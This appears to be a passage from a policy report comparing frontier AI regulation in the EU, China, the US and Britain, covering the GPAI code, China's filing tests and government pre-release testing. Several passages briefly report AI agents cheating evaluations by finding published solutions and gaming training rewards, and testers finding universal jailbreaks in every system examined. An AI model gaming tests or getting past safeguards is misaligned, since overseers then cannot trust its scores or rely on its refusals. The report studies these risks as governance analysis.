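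The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

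In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. In its letters, the Office now assumes that a company has already checked whether its models have systemic risk, written its documentation and either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. If non-signatories have to meet the substance of all three chapters anyway, Meta has gained less by refusing to sign than it might have hoped.

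The AI Office has since sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. By early December, it had not publicly used its powers to evaluate a model, restrict one or impose a fine. The Commission began enforcing the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, in roughly the same way. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

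The AI Omnibus, which simplifies the AI Act, has left these duties and powers in place. It mainly delays the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) adds that the AI Office, which supervises frontier developers, gains oversight of some AI systems, including ones inside large online platforms and search engines.

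### Did developers weaken the code?

Critics of the code argue that the companies it covers helped to write it and weakened it. The drafts give them some support, especially on copyright. According to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, the second draft would have required companies to make reasonable efforts to check whether datasets they obtained from others complied with copyright law. The third draft required only reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawler that collected the data had followed websites' instructions.

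According to COMMUNIA (2025), an association that promotes the public domain, the final text also drops a measure against "memorisation", which is when a model stores passages of its training data closely enough to reproduce them. Companies must instead use technical safeguards against infringing outputs.

The safety chapter also became shorter. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final code has 10. The third draft had already dropped the planned performance indicators, which would have made it easier to tell whether a company had kept a commitment.

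None of this proves that lobbying caused the changes. The chair of the copyright group justified reconsidering the memorisation measure on the grounds that the law doesn't define the term. Counting commitments is also a crude test, since drafters can merge several into one. The experts who led work on the safety chapter acknowledged "difficult trade-offs", but called it the best framework of its kind in the world.

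The White House and Seoul pledges let developers choose what to publish, and nobody received the rest. Five frontier developers have agreed under the code to give a regulator their full frameworks, their test results with samples, and their reasons for releasing each model with systemic risk. Some have also explained their approach publicly, as OpenAI did in July 2026 (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

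The criticism is therefore stronger on copyright and public disclosure than on safety reporting. Lobbying may have weakened the safety chapter too, but the chapter still yielded documents that no earlier scheme had.

The quality of those documents is harder to judge because the AI Office must keep them confidential. The training-content summaries are public, however, and the AI Accountability Lab graded 38 of them, mostly giving a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No company named the specific websites it had crawled, although companies are asked to do so in the official template. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the lab acknowledges that one summary might lawfully cover both.

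The lab accuses most providers of box-ticking. Its grades reflect its own reading of the law, and the act requires the summaries separately from the code. But some of the companies it criticises, including Google and Mistral, have signed the code, so a signature doesn't guarantee careful paperwork. A company may take more care over a report that officials can question than over one it expects few people to read, though it may also guess that the officials are too busy to question it.

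Staffing is the main reason to doubt that the AI Office can use the information it receives. When the code came out, the experts who drafted the safety chapter recommended expanding the office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the act to 200. They also called for higher pay and faster hiring, noting that Britain's AI Security Institute had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind although it had no law to enforce.

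In May 2026, Christoph still described the unit as small. He cited a report by the non-profit Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In October, the Commission still faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

The experts had also assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. Unless the AI Office sets enforcement priorities, as the experts suggested, its small staff will have to divide its time between the most important reports and a growing number of reports on models that pass the compute threshold but are no longer especially dangerous.

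## Registration before launch in China

Before a company in China can open a chatbot to the public, the service must pass a security assessment and the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, must add it to an official list. Officials call this procedure *bei'an*, usually translated as filing. The regulator's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives a total of 1,245 filed generative AI services by 31 October 2026. In the EU, by contrast, a developer needs no approval before releasing a model.

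### Three procedures, often for one product

The duty to register before launch comes from the Interim Measures of August 2023, which seven national authorities issued together, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). It formally applies to services with "public opinion attributes" or the "capacity for social mobilisation", but in practice it covers every public-facing AI service, including foreign ones, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026).

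Companies face three separate procedures, and news reports often mix up their totals.

| Procedure | What it covers | Who handles it | Latest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Algorithms that recommend, rank, filter or generate content | National office, online | 5,822 (November 2025) |
| Generative AI filing | Public generative AI services, unless they only call a model already on the list | Provincial office, then national office | 1,245 (31 October 2026) |
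| Application registration | Products that call a filed model, usually through a programming interface (API) | Local office | 955 (31 October 2026) |

Algorithm filing, the oldest registration requirement, began in 2022 with the systems that choose what people see in news and video feeds. Rules of January 2023 extended it to synthetic media. The 2023 rules apply both to the company that offers a service and to the one that supplies the technology behind it (解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*). The provider completes a self-assessment template for its type of algorithm.

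A new chatbot needs both an algorithm filing and a generative AI filing, which lawyers call "dual filing". *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sets out which office handles each. The generative AI filing is much more demanding. Besides the online forms, the provider submits its user agreement, its rules for the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The provider then goes through rounds of consultation and testing with the local office. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this offline stage.

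Registration is less demanding because the regulator has already assessed the underlying model. It mainly records who is using that model and for what.

### What the assessment tests

Since 1 November 2025, the benchmark for generative AI filing has been a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but providers who want to pass treat it as a requirement. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) gives the full text in English translation. Two frontier developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, were among the organisations that drafted the standard, so companies helped shape the rules that apply to them, as they did with the EU code.

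The standard lists 31 risks in training data and generated content. Eight concern "socialist core values", starting with incitement to subvert state power. Nine are forms of discrimination, and five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property. Seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

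| What is tested | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | 96% free of illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | 98% |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by people and again by software | 1,000 questions for each check | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
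| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The provider draws these questions from banks that it builds and must update every month. The main bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, and each of the two refusal banks at least 500. The provider must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. If more than 5% of the material from a website or other data source is illegal or harmful, the provider may not train on that source.

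The 90% mark applies to the model's answers before any filter removes bad ones, so a company can't pass that test by adding a strict filter to a model that produces too many bad answers.

A model also can't pass by refusing to discuss politics, because the bank of questions it should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. It has to answer nearly all of these without producing content that falls under any of the 31 risks, which is probably harder than learning to refuse.

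### A chatbot goes through the procedure

Suppose a Beijing start-up has trained its own model and wants to launch a chatbot in spring 2027. It submits the algorithm filing online and starts testing the model against the standard.

Reviewers read 4,000 items of training text and flag 120, so the data passes with 97% acceptable. A software check of a tenth of the data also passes, at 98.5%. On 1,000 risky questions, reviewers find 60 bad answers and the software finds 80, so the model scores 94% and 92%. The model refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%), but it also refuses 24 of the 300 it should answer (8%). The second rate is too high, so the company has to retrain the model to refuse less often. On the second attempt, the model wrongly refuses 12 (4%).

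The company takes its results and documents to Beijing's internet regulator on 1 March. Officials ask questions, test the chatbot themselves and may tell the company to fix problems. Once they are satisfied, the national office completes the filing and issues a number, after which the company can launch. Beijing had cut the average time for filing to two months by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), so the number might arrive around 1 May. The chatbot might not appear on the public list until July, because the regulator now announces new entries in two-month batches.

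An insurer that uses this model's API to build a claims assistant has much less to do. It registers the assistant with the regulator's local office and shows users the underlying model's name and filing number.

After launch, the start-up must report changes to its filed information within ten working days. A major upgrade to the model calls for a new safety assessment, but under the standard the company does the assessment itself. A frontier developer's next model can therefore differ greatly from the one officials saw. The regulator announced only one change to an existing filing in September and October 2026, when the list held more than 1,100 services.

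A company that skips the procedure risks a forced takedown, a fine or, in extreme cases, criminal charges against the people responsible. Some app stores also refuse new apps that have no filing number. In July 2026, the regulator announced that the first phase of a campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Many of those cases may have been unrelated to filing, but 14,000 is more than six times the number of filed services and registered applications combined. Evidently, many AI products reach the public without going through either procedure, or break the rules afterwards.

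### What the count measures

The list has grown faster each year.

| Date | Filed services | Added since the previous row | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | | |
| December 2024 | 302 | 238 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 446 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 497 in ten months | 955 |

The first two totals come from the regulator's annual report, as summarised in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025). *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) gives the figures for the end of 2025. Growth has also sped up within 2026, from 48 services added in January and February (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026) to 124 in July and August (Yicai, *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026) and 133 in September and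 October.

These are cumulative counts of services that completed the procedure. The regulator's notices don't include how many applications failed or how many companies gave up, so outsiders can't work out a pass rate. The totals are also a poor measure of frontier AI, because a small company's customer-service bot counts as much as the main chatbot of Alibaba or ByteDance. Three of the 133 latest additions run on mobile phones, where a model has to be small.

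Entries also do not correspond one-to-one with models. By November 2025, DeepSeek had released several major models but made only two algorithm filings. The first filing appeared in June 2024, seven months before the launch that made the company famous. DeepSeek's chatbot was also among the 346 generative AI services that had completed filing by March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

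Local governments have reasons to want many registrations. Shenzhen pays up to 1 million yuan, roughly $140,000, for each registered algorithm. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) advertises the city's 30% share of the country's filed models. The count partly reflects industrial policy, and some of the growth may come from companies registering to collect a subsidy.

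All five Chinese frontier developers run public chatbots in mainland China, so they all have to file, although none has signed the EU's code.

### Severe risks

The standard's list of 31 risks doesn't mention weapons, hacking or loss of control. A recipe for a nerve agent would probably count as a bad answer, since the list includes promoting terrorism, endangering national security and any other illegal content. But the provider doesn't have to write any questions about chemical or biological weapons, or find out whether its model could help someone make one.

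The pass marks also suit ordinary content better than catastrophic risks. The main bank must have at least 50 questions on terrorism and extremism. If it has exactly 50 out of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25. A model could get all of those wrong and lose only 2.5 percentage points, so it could still reach the 90% pass mark. An average makes sense for rude or biased answers, where the harm adds up slowly, but one useful answer about weapons may be enough to help someone cause serious harm.

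A question-and-answer test also misses what an AI agent does, such as breaking into a computer system during a task. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the Chinese regime covers AI output more completely than any other regime but covers agents "not at all". Filing also leaves out models that a developer uses only in-house, which California's law covers.

ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* summarises an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing who helped draft the standard. According to the summary, Chinese rules don't require developers to attack their own frontier models regularly in search of dangerous behaviour, and instead rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

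Even so, official attention to these risks has grown quickly. *AI Safety in China #24*, a briefing from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that a state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Then, in July 2026, President Xi Jinping warned of losing control of AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first known mention of that risk. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum published by Stanford's DigiChina, contributors doubted that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it.

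Two months later, the doubt was harder to justify, at least about the regulator. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September that the regulator had flagged both loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology. On 14 September, the government issued a new version of its main guidance document, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), at a cybersecurity event in Jinan (China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026)). TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, wrote the framework under the regulator's guidance. The preface says that models have begun to improve themselves, and calls for vigilance about whether the technology will develop beyond what humans can foresee and control. A long appendix covers managing the risks of agents.

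The framework is guidance, however, and filing still depends on the 2025 standard, which doesn't test for some of the risks that worry officials.

### New rules in 2025 and 2026

China has no general AI law. One has been on the State Council's legislative plan since 2023, and in July 2026 the government's main planning agency said it would speed up work on it. Scholars had published their own drafts by October. In the meantime, regulators have added rules one at a time.

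| Date | Change | New duties for developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | Measures for labelling AI-generated content | Visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | None; guidance |
| 1 November 2025 | Standard GB/T 45654-2025 | The tests for filing |
| 1 January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | None specific to AI |
| July 2026 | Interim measures on human-like AI services | Includes a ban on AI partners for minors |
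| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | None; guidance |

The labelling rules are the broadest of these, covering generated text, images, audio and video. An AI-written newspaper article in China should carry a visible notice. Pictures also carry a hidden mark that software can find even if someone crops out the notice. Unlike the EU's labelling duties, China's rules have no accompanying voluntary code for companies to sign. In February 2026, the regulator cracked down on false information that lacked AI labels, according to Merits & Tree.

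Legislators added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but it creates no binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The clause mentions risk monitoring and assessment, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes, but it is in a chapter on what the state will support and promote. Concordia AI sees it as a sign that Beijing prefers adding AI provisions to existing laws over passing a separate AI law.

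Filing can expand quickly to new kinds of services. The measures on human-like services, which cover chatbots that act as companions, took effect in July 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the ban on partners for minors. By the end of October, the regulator had filed one human-like service under a separate category.

China's rules may cover agents next. The standards committee is developing a mandatory standard called General Security Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Agent Application, according to *Boiling the Frog* (2026). Another official report proposes eight agent standards, six of them for the next year or two. These deal mostly with data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread between systems, though some would limit an agent's autonomy or let people intervene.

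### Voluntary commitments and the laboratories

Chinese companies have also made safety commitments that go beyond filing. The AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed industry body, published the commitments in December 2024, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) listed them among the main developments of that winter. Seventeen companies take part, according to China Daily, which cites the International AI Safety Report 2026. The signatories, including DeepSeek, promised to test their own models for severe risks by attacking them, and to be more open about what the models can do.

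This resembles the Seoul pledge, but it has led to fewer published frameworks. Zhu's collection contains none from the five Chinese frontier developers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote the best-known Chinese framework with Concordia AI in 2025. It sets "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning, but it doesn't bind any of the five companies.

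Since then, the companies have mostly disclosed information about particular products. In August 2026, Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, withheld the downloadable weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The filing standard includes no test for that ability. By late October, Moonshot AI had limited the use of its Kimi models in cyberattacks, DeepSeek had described how it stops agents from gaming their training rewards, and ByteDance had a new safety department.

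These steps went beyond what the 2025 standard required, which suggests that Chinese developers do more than the regulator checks. Still, researchers who visited the Shanghai conference in July found that frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority (Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026)). Several people they met partly blamed US chip restrictions, which they argued can undermine safety.

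Outside testing fills some of the gap. A Concordia AI project, introduced in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, monitors models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers for hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk scores had risen severalfold. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a state-backed testing institution has also widened its safety benchmark to include frontier risks. Developers can complete a filing without scoring well on Concordia AI's tests or the state-backed benchmark.

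### Wide participation, or content control?

China's registration scheme arguably has the widest participation of any AI scheme in the world. It has more than 1,200 filed services, compared with 21 full signatories for the EU's code and six for the White House accord, and companies can't decline to take part. They submit test results, keyword lists and details of their training data. Officials review each service before its public launch, which no American law now in force requires, and a company that fails the review can't launch.

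The opposing view is that providers are participating in a system of content control. The standard's longest keyword list, with at least 200 keywords for each risk, covers violations of socialist core values. A provider can complete every step and learn a lot about how its model discusses Chinese history, but nothing about whether the model could help a novice culture a pathogen. Participation is also weak evidence of commitment, because providers that don't participate face a takedown order.

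I find the second view more convincing on frontier safety, though it understates how useful the registration system could be. Some of the 31 risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination, would worry a regulator anywhere. Pi and colleagues also point out that officials can build on a register. Officials have already used this one to add labelling duties and cover companion chatbots without creating a new agency. If the regulator decided to test for dangerous capabilities, it would already have a legal requirement for developers to file, offices in every province and contact with every Chinese frontier developer, none of which the US government has.

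It is unclear whether officials could run such tests. Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify even the documents they now receive. The editor of the CSET translation questions how enforceable the stricter parts of the standard are when companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. A few people can check 300 refusals in a day or two, but measuring whether an agent can break into a well-defended network requires specialists, a realistic target and a lot of computing power. Filing takes two months on average, which leaves little time for such a test.

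Companies outside the Chinese system also get poor results on severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: DeepSeek, which had filed its chatbot as China's rules require; xAI, which has a published framework under California's law; and Mistral, which has signed the EU code in full.

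## Testing of models by governments before release

Government specialists in the United States and Britain test frontier models for severe risks that China's filing procedure leaves out, such as help with hacking or biological weapons. The two main testing bodies are CAISI, a small centre in the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute. Developers give them access voluntarily, and neither body can require it or block a release.

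### What happens in a test

The developer and the testing body first sign an agreement on matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and joint research. The developer then lets the testers use the model before release, usually through an API so that the weights stay with the company.

Developers also frequently supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Suppose the ordinary version of a model refuses 97 out of 100 hard questions about dangerous biology, while the version without safeguards answers 70 of them correctly. The model has the knowledge, so the public's protection depends on how hard the refusals are to get around. If the version without safeguards answered only 10 correctly, weak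 refusals would matter much less.

American tests focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. For hacking, testers typically give the model software tools and a practice target, then record how far it gets. For biology and chemistry, they can use questions written by experts and problems from laboratory work, and compare the model's answers with those of earlier models or human specialists. Testers also look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

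Scores from such tests need careful interpretation. An AI agent may do better with a larger computing budget, as the British institute found. It may also cheat, and CAISI has described agents that did so in evaluations, for example by finding published solutions online. The developer may also keep changing the model after the testers have seen it.

Finally, the testers tell the developer what they found. In the United States, experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The developer then decides whether to fix a problem, delay the release or release the model anyway. Even California's law doesn't require developers to follow outside evaluators' advice.

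### CAISSI's agreements with developers

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In August 2024 it signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. It and its British counterpart tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results late that year. In the American tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 publicly available hacking exercises, compared with 35% for the best earlier model tested. The institutes cautioned that they had limited time and resources.

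The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The centre kept testing models, although observers had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda. The government had renegotiated these older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan, but the announcement doesn't list the changes.

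All of the five American frontier developers except Meta have an announced agreement. CAISI also evaluates Chinese models, but its published assessments cover models already released.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The total may include tests done after release, since the agreements cover testing both before and after release and CAISI gave no breakdown. The total therefore doesn't show how many models officials examined in time to influence a launch.

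The centre's current mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Loss of control isn't among these examples, although the wording doesn't exclude it. CAISSI must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it both examines companies' products and defends those companies' interests abroad.

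### The procedure in Executive Order 14409

CAISI has only a minor role in the federal testing scheme that Trump ordered on 2 June 2026. The White House gave the main work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Commerce Department is consulted through the director of NIST. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the choice of an intelligence agency to lead the evaluation of commercial AI significant.

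The order sets out three voluntary steps for a developer:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using the classified cyber benchmark and consulting other officials.
2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The government must protect the company's secrets and guard against leaks by insiders.
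3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order doesn't define "trusted partners" (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). A hospital network or an electricity company might qualify, since either could use a strong hacking model to find weaknesses in its own systems before criminals do. Early access could also give a software company a head start over its competitors.

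The 30 days run before the trusted partners get access, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on the length of the partners' stage. If a developer plans to give its partners a model on 1 March 2027, the government's access could begin on 30 January. If the partners then spend three weeks repairing their systems, the public gets the model on 22 March, 51 days after officials first saw it.

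Thirty days is much shorter than the period the government had considered. According to The Next Web, the draft that Trump rejected on 21 May proposed a mandatory 90-day review and formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Trump said at the time that he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. PBS reported that some in the industry had also expected a period longer than 30 days.

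A longer window would let testers repeat experiments and try more ways around the safeguards. It would also put the developer at a greater commercial disadvantage in a market where companies release new models every few weeks or months. Thirty days is probably enough to run existing tests, but short for designing new ones when a model shows an unexpected ability.

### The restrictions of June 2026

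Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could get a model off the market without the new procedure. On 12 June it sent Anthropic a directive under export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The directive barred foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works on checks on presidential power, says in a court filing, *Complaint* (2026), that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and suspended access worldwide. The government had never before used this authority to restrict access to an AI model.

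Officials had worried about the Mythos models since April, when Anthropic warned that an earlier version was very good at finding software flaws. But the June directive did not result from the kind of test the order describes, because the process for such tests didn't exist yet. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the decision to a jailbreak report, apparently from Amazon, and calls the decision "entirely arbitrary". The article notes that the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the administration's motive hard to judge.

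On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Four days later, it lifted all export controls on both models. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. OpenAI objected to making such government vetting "the long-term default", as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

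Accounts differ on how much control the government had over who OpenAI's customers were. O'Brien writes that the administration had to approve them. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. The broad launch was approved on 8 July, twelve days after the limited one.

These events led critics to question whether the scheme is voluntary. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that three steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone: the government sets a standard, influences who gets a model early, and tells the company when it can launch more widely. A developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products in ninety minutes has good reason to agree when the government asks.

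The order states that it creates no power to require a licence or advance clearance. An analysis in Just Security adds that the administration would need an existing or new statute to create such a system lawfully, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt without one. This is a good account of the law, but a developer that won in court after a month would still have lost a month of sales.

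There is strong evidence of de facto licensing in June and early July. Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open one, so the government clearly changed the release even though no law required OpenAI to obey. It is harder to say whether officials still have that influence. The Brennan Center (2026) suggested in mid-June that the ban on foreign users might be a preview of how federal AI regulation would work, but nobody had yet seen the voluntary framework meant to provide an orderly alternative.

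### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed this two days later and said there would be a meeting with industry partners, but did not describe what the framework contains. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. An official told reporters that this didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it.

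*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the framework. Open-source developers largely didn't get to see it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups on both the left and the right want the text published. A company that knows the rules can prepare the right evidence and plan its launch around the review, while a newcomer has to ask the government whether the rules even apply.

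Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It asked for the framework, the participants, the terms and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not for the classified benchmark. The government soon released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of interest was blacked out. The pages did show that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

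The government and Protect Democracy reached an agreement in the case in September. But the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government had not published the framework by early December 2026.

It is unclear whether developers have used the framework. Protect Democracy alleges that new models are going through the review, but only "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes without direct proof. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 came before the framework was complete, so they don't show that it works. The government has not published a list of participants or reviewed models. Several American developers have released frontier models since August, but the launches don't show which of them, if any, followed the procedure.

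A related part of the order is more visibly in use. On 14 July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. The White House said the clearinghouse had already begun receiving and ranking them. Sharing this information may help defenders when a model finds many flaws at once, but it doesn't show whether the model was safe to release.

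### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British institute publishes much more about its tests than the American center, CAISI, and has much more money. The British government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, some from leading AI companies. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth as much, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News.

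At a summit in Britain in November 2023, companies agreed to government testing, but access came slowly at first. Politico reported in April 2024 that, among the leading developers it had asked about, only Google DeepMind had given Britain's AI Safety Institute anything close to access before release. Anthropic provided Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch that June, and joint tests with the American institute followed. Anthropic and OpenAI signed broader memoranda with the British government in 2025.

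By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. That figure includes models it tested only after release. Its testing is broader than CAISI's stated priorities and covers whether a model could escape human control or copy itself to other computers.

The report found that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time on average, up from around a tenth in early 2024. In 2025, the institute also tested the first model that could complete some tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience.

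Safeguards had improved too, though unevenly. The testers found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system they examined. Finding one for biological misuse took an expert about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. This increase in effort, at least 40-fold, could discourage a casual attacker but probably not a patient one. The report doesn't name the two models, so customers can't use the finding to choose between them.

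The institute sometimes publishes results for a named model. In April 2026, it tested Claude Mythos Preview, the version that had alarmed American officials. It was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 out of 10 attempts. The institute cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result didn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. Even so, the institute gave the British public a clearer account of the model's abilities than CAISI had given Americans.

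### Other institutes and their network

Institutes in other countries mostly work on methods and guidance. The EU's AI Office is the exception because it can order a developer to provide access to a model for evaluation.

| Country or bloc | Body and start date | Main role | Can it compel access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISSI; began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute | Tests models under agreements with developers | No |
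| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, November 2023 | Tests models and publishes research | No |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, February 2024 | Guides to evaluation and to attacking one's own systems | No |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute at Nanyang Technological University, May 2024 | Testing methods, including for Asian languages | No |
| EU | AI Office, 2024 | Supervises developers under the AI Act | Yes |
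| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Research and evaluation within a state-funded research institute | No |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced January 2025 | Research through a network of universities and other partners | No |

Japan's institute has moved closest to the British model in one respect, by signing a cooperation memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025, though the memorandum alone doesn't show that the institute receives unreleased models. Singapore has been especially active in testing models in languages other than English, which matters because a safeguard trained mostly on English may fail in Malay or Telugu.

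The network of these institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten original members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator.

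Members have run joint exercises to check whether different institutes get the same result from the same test. The first, in 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1, a model that anyone could download. A second compared two open models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. A third, in 2025, tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

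These exercises addressed a measurement problem. Small differences in the prompt, the translation or the available tools can change an agent's score, so a regulator in Seoul can't simply rely on a result from London. But the institutes were testing their own methods on models that were already public, and the exercises didn't give the smaller institutes a say in whether a developer released its next model.

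### How strong is voluntary testing?

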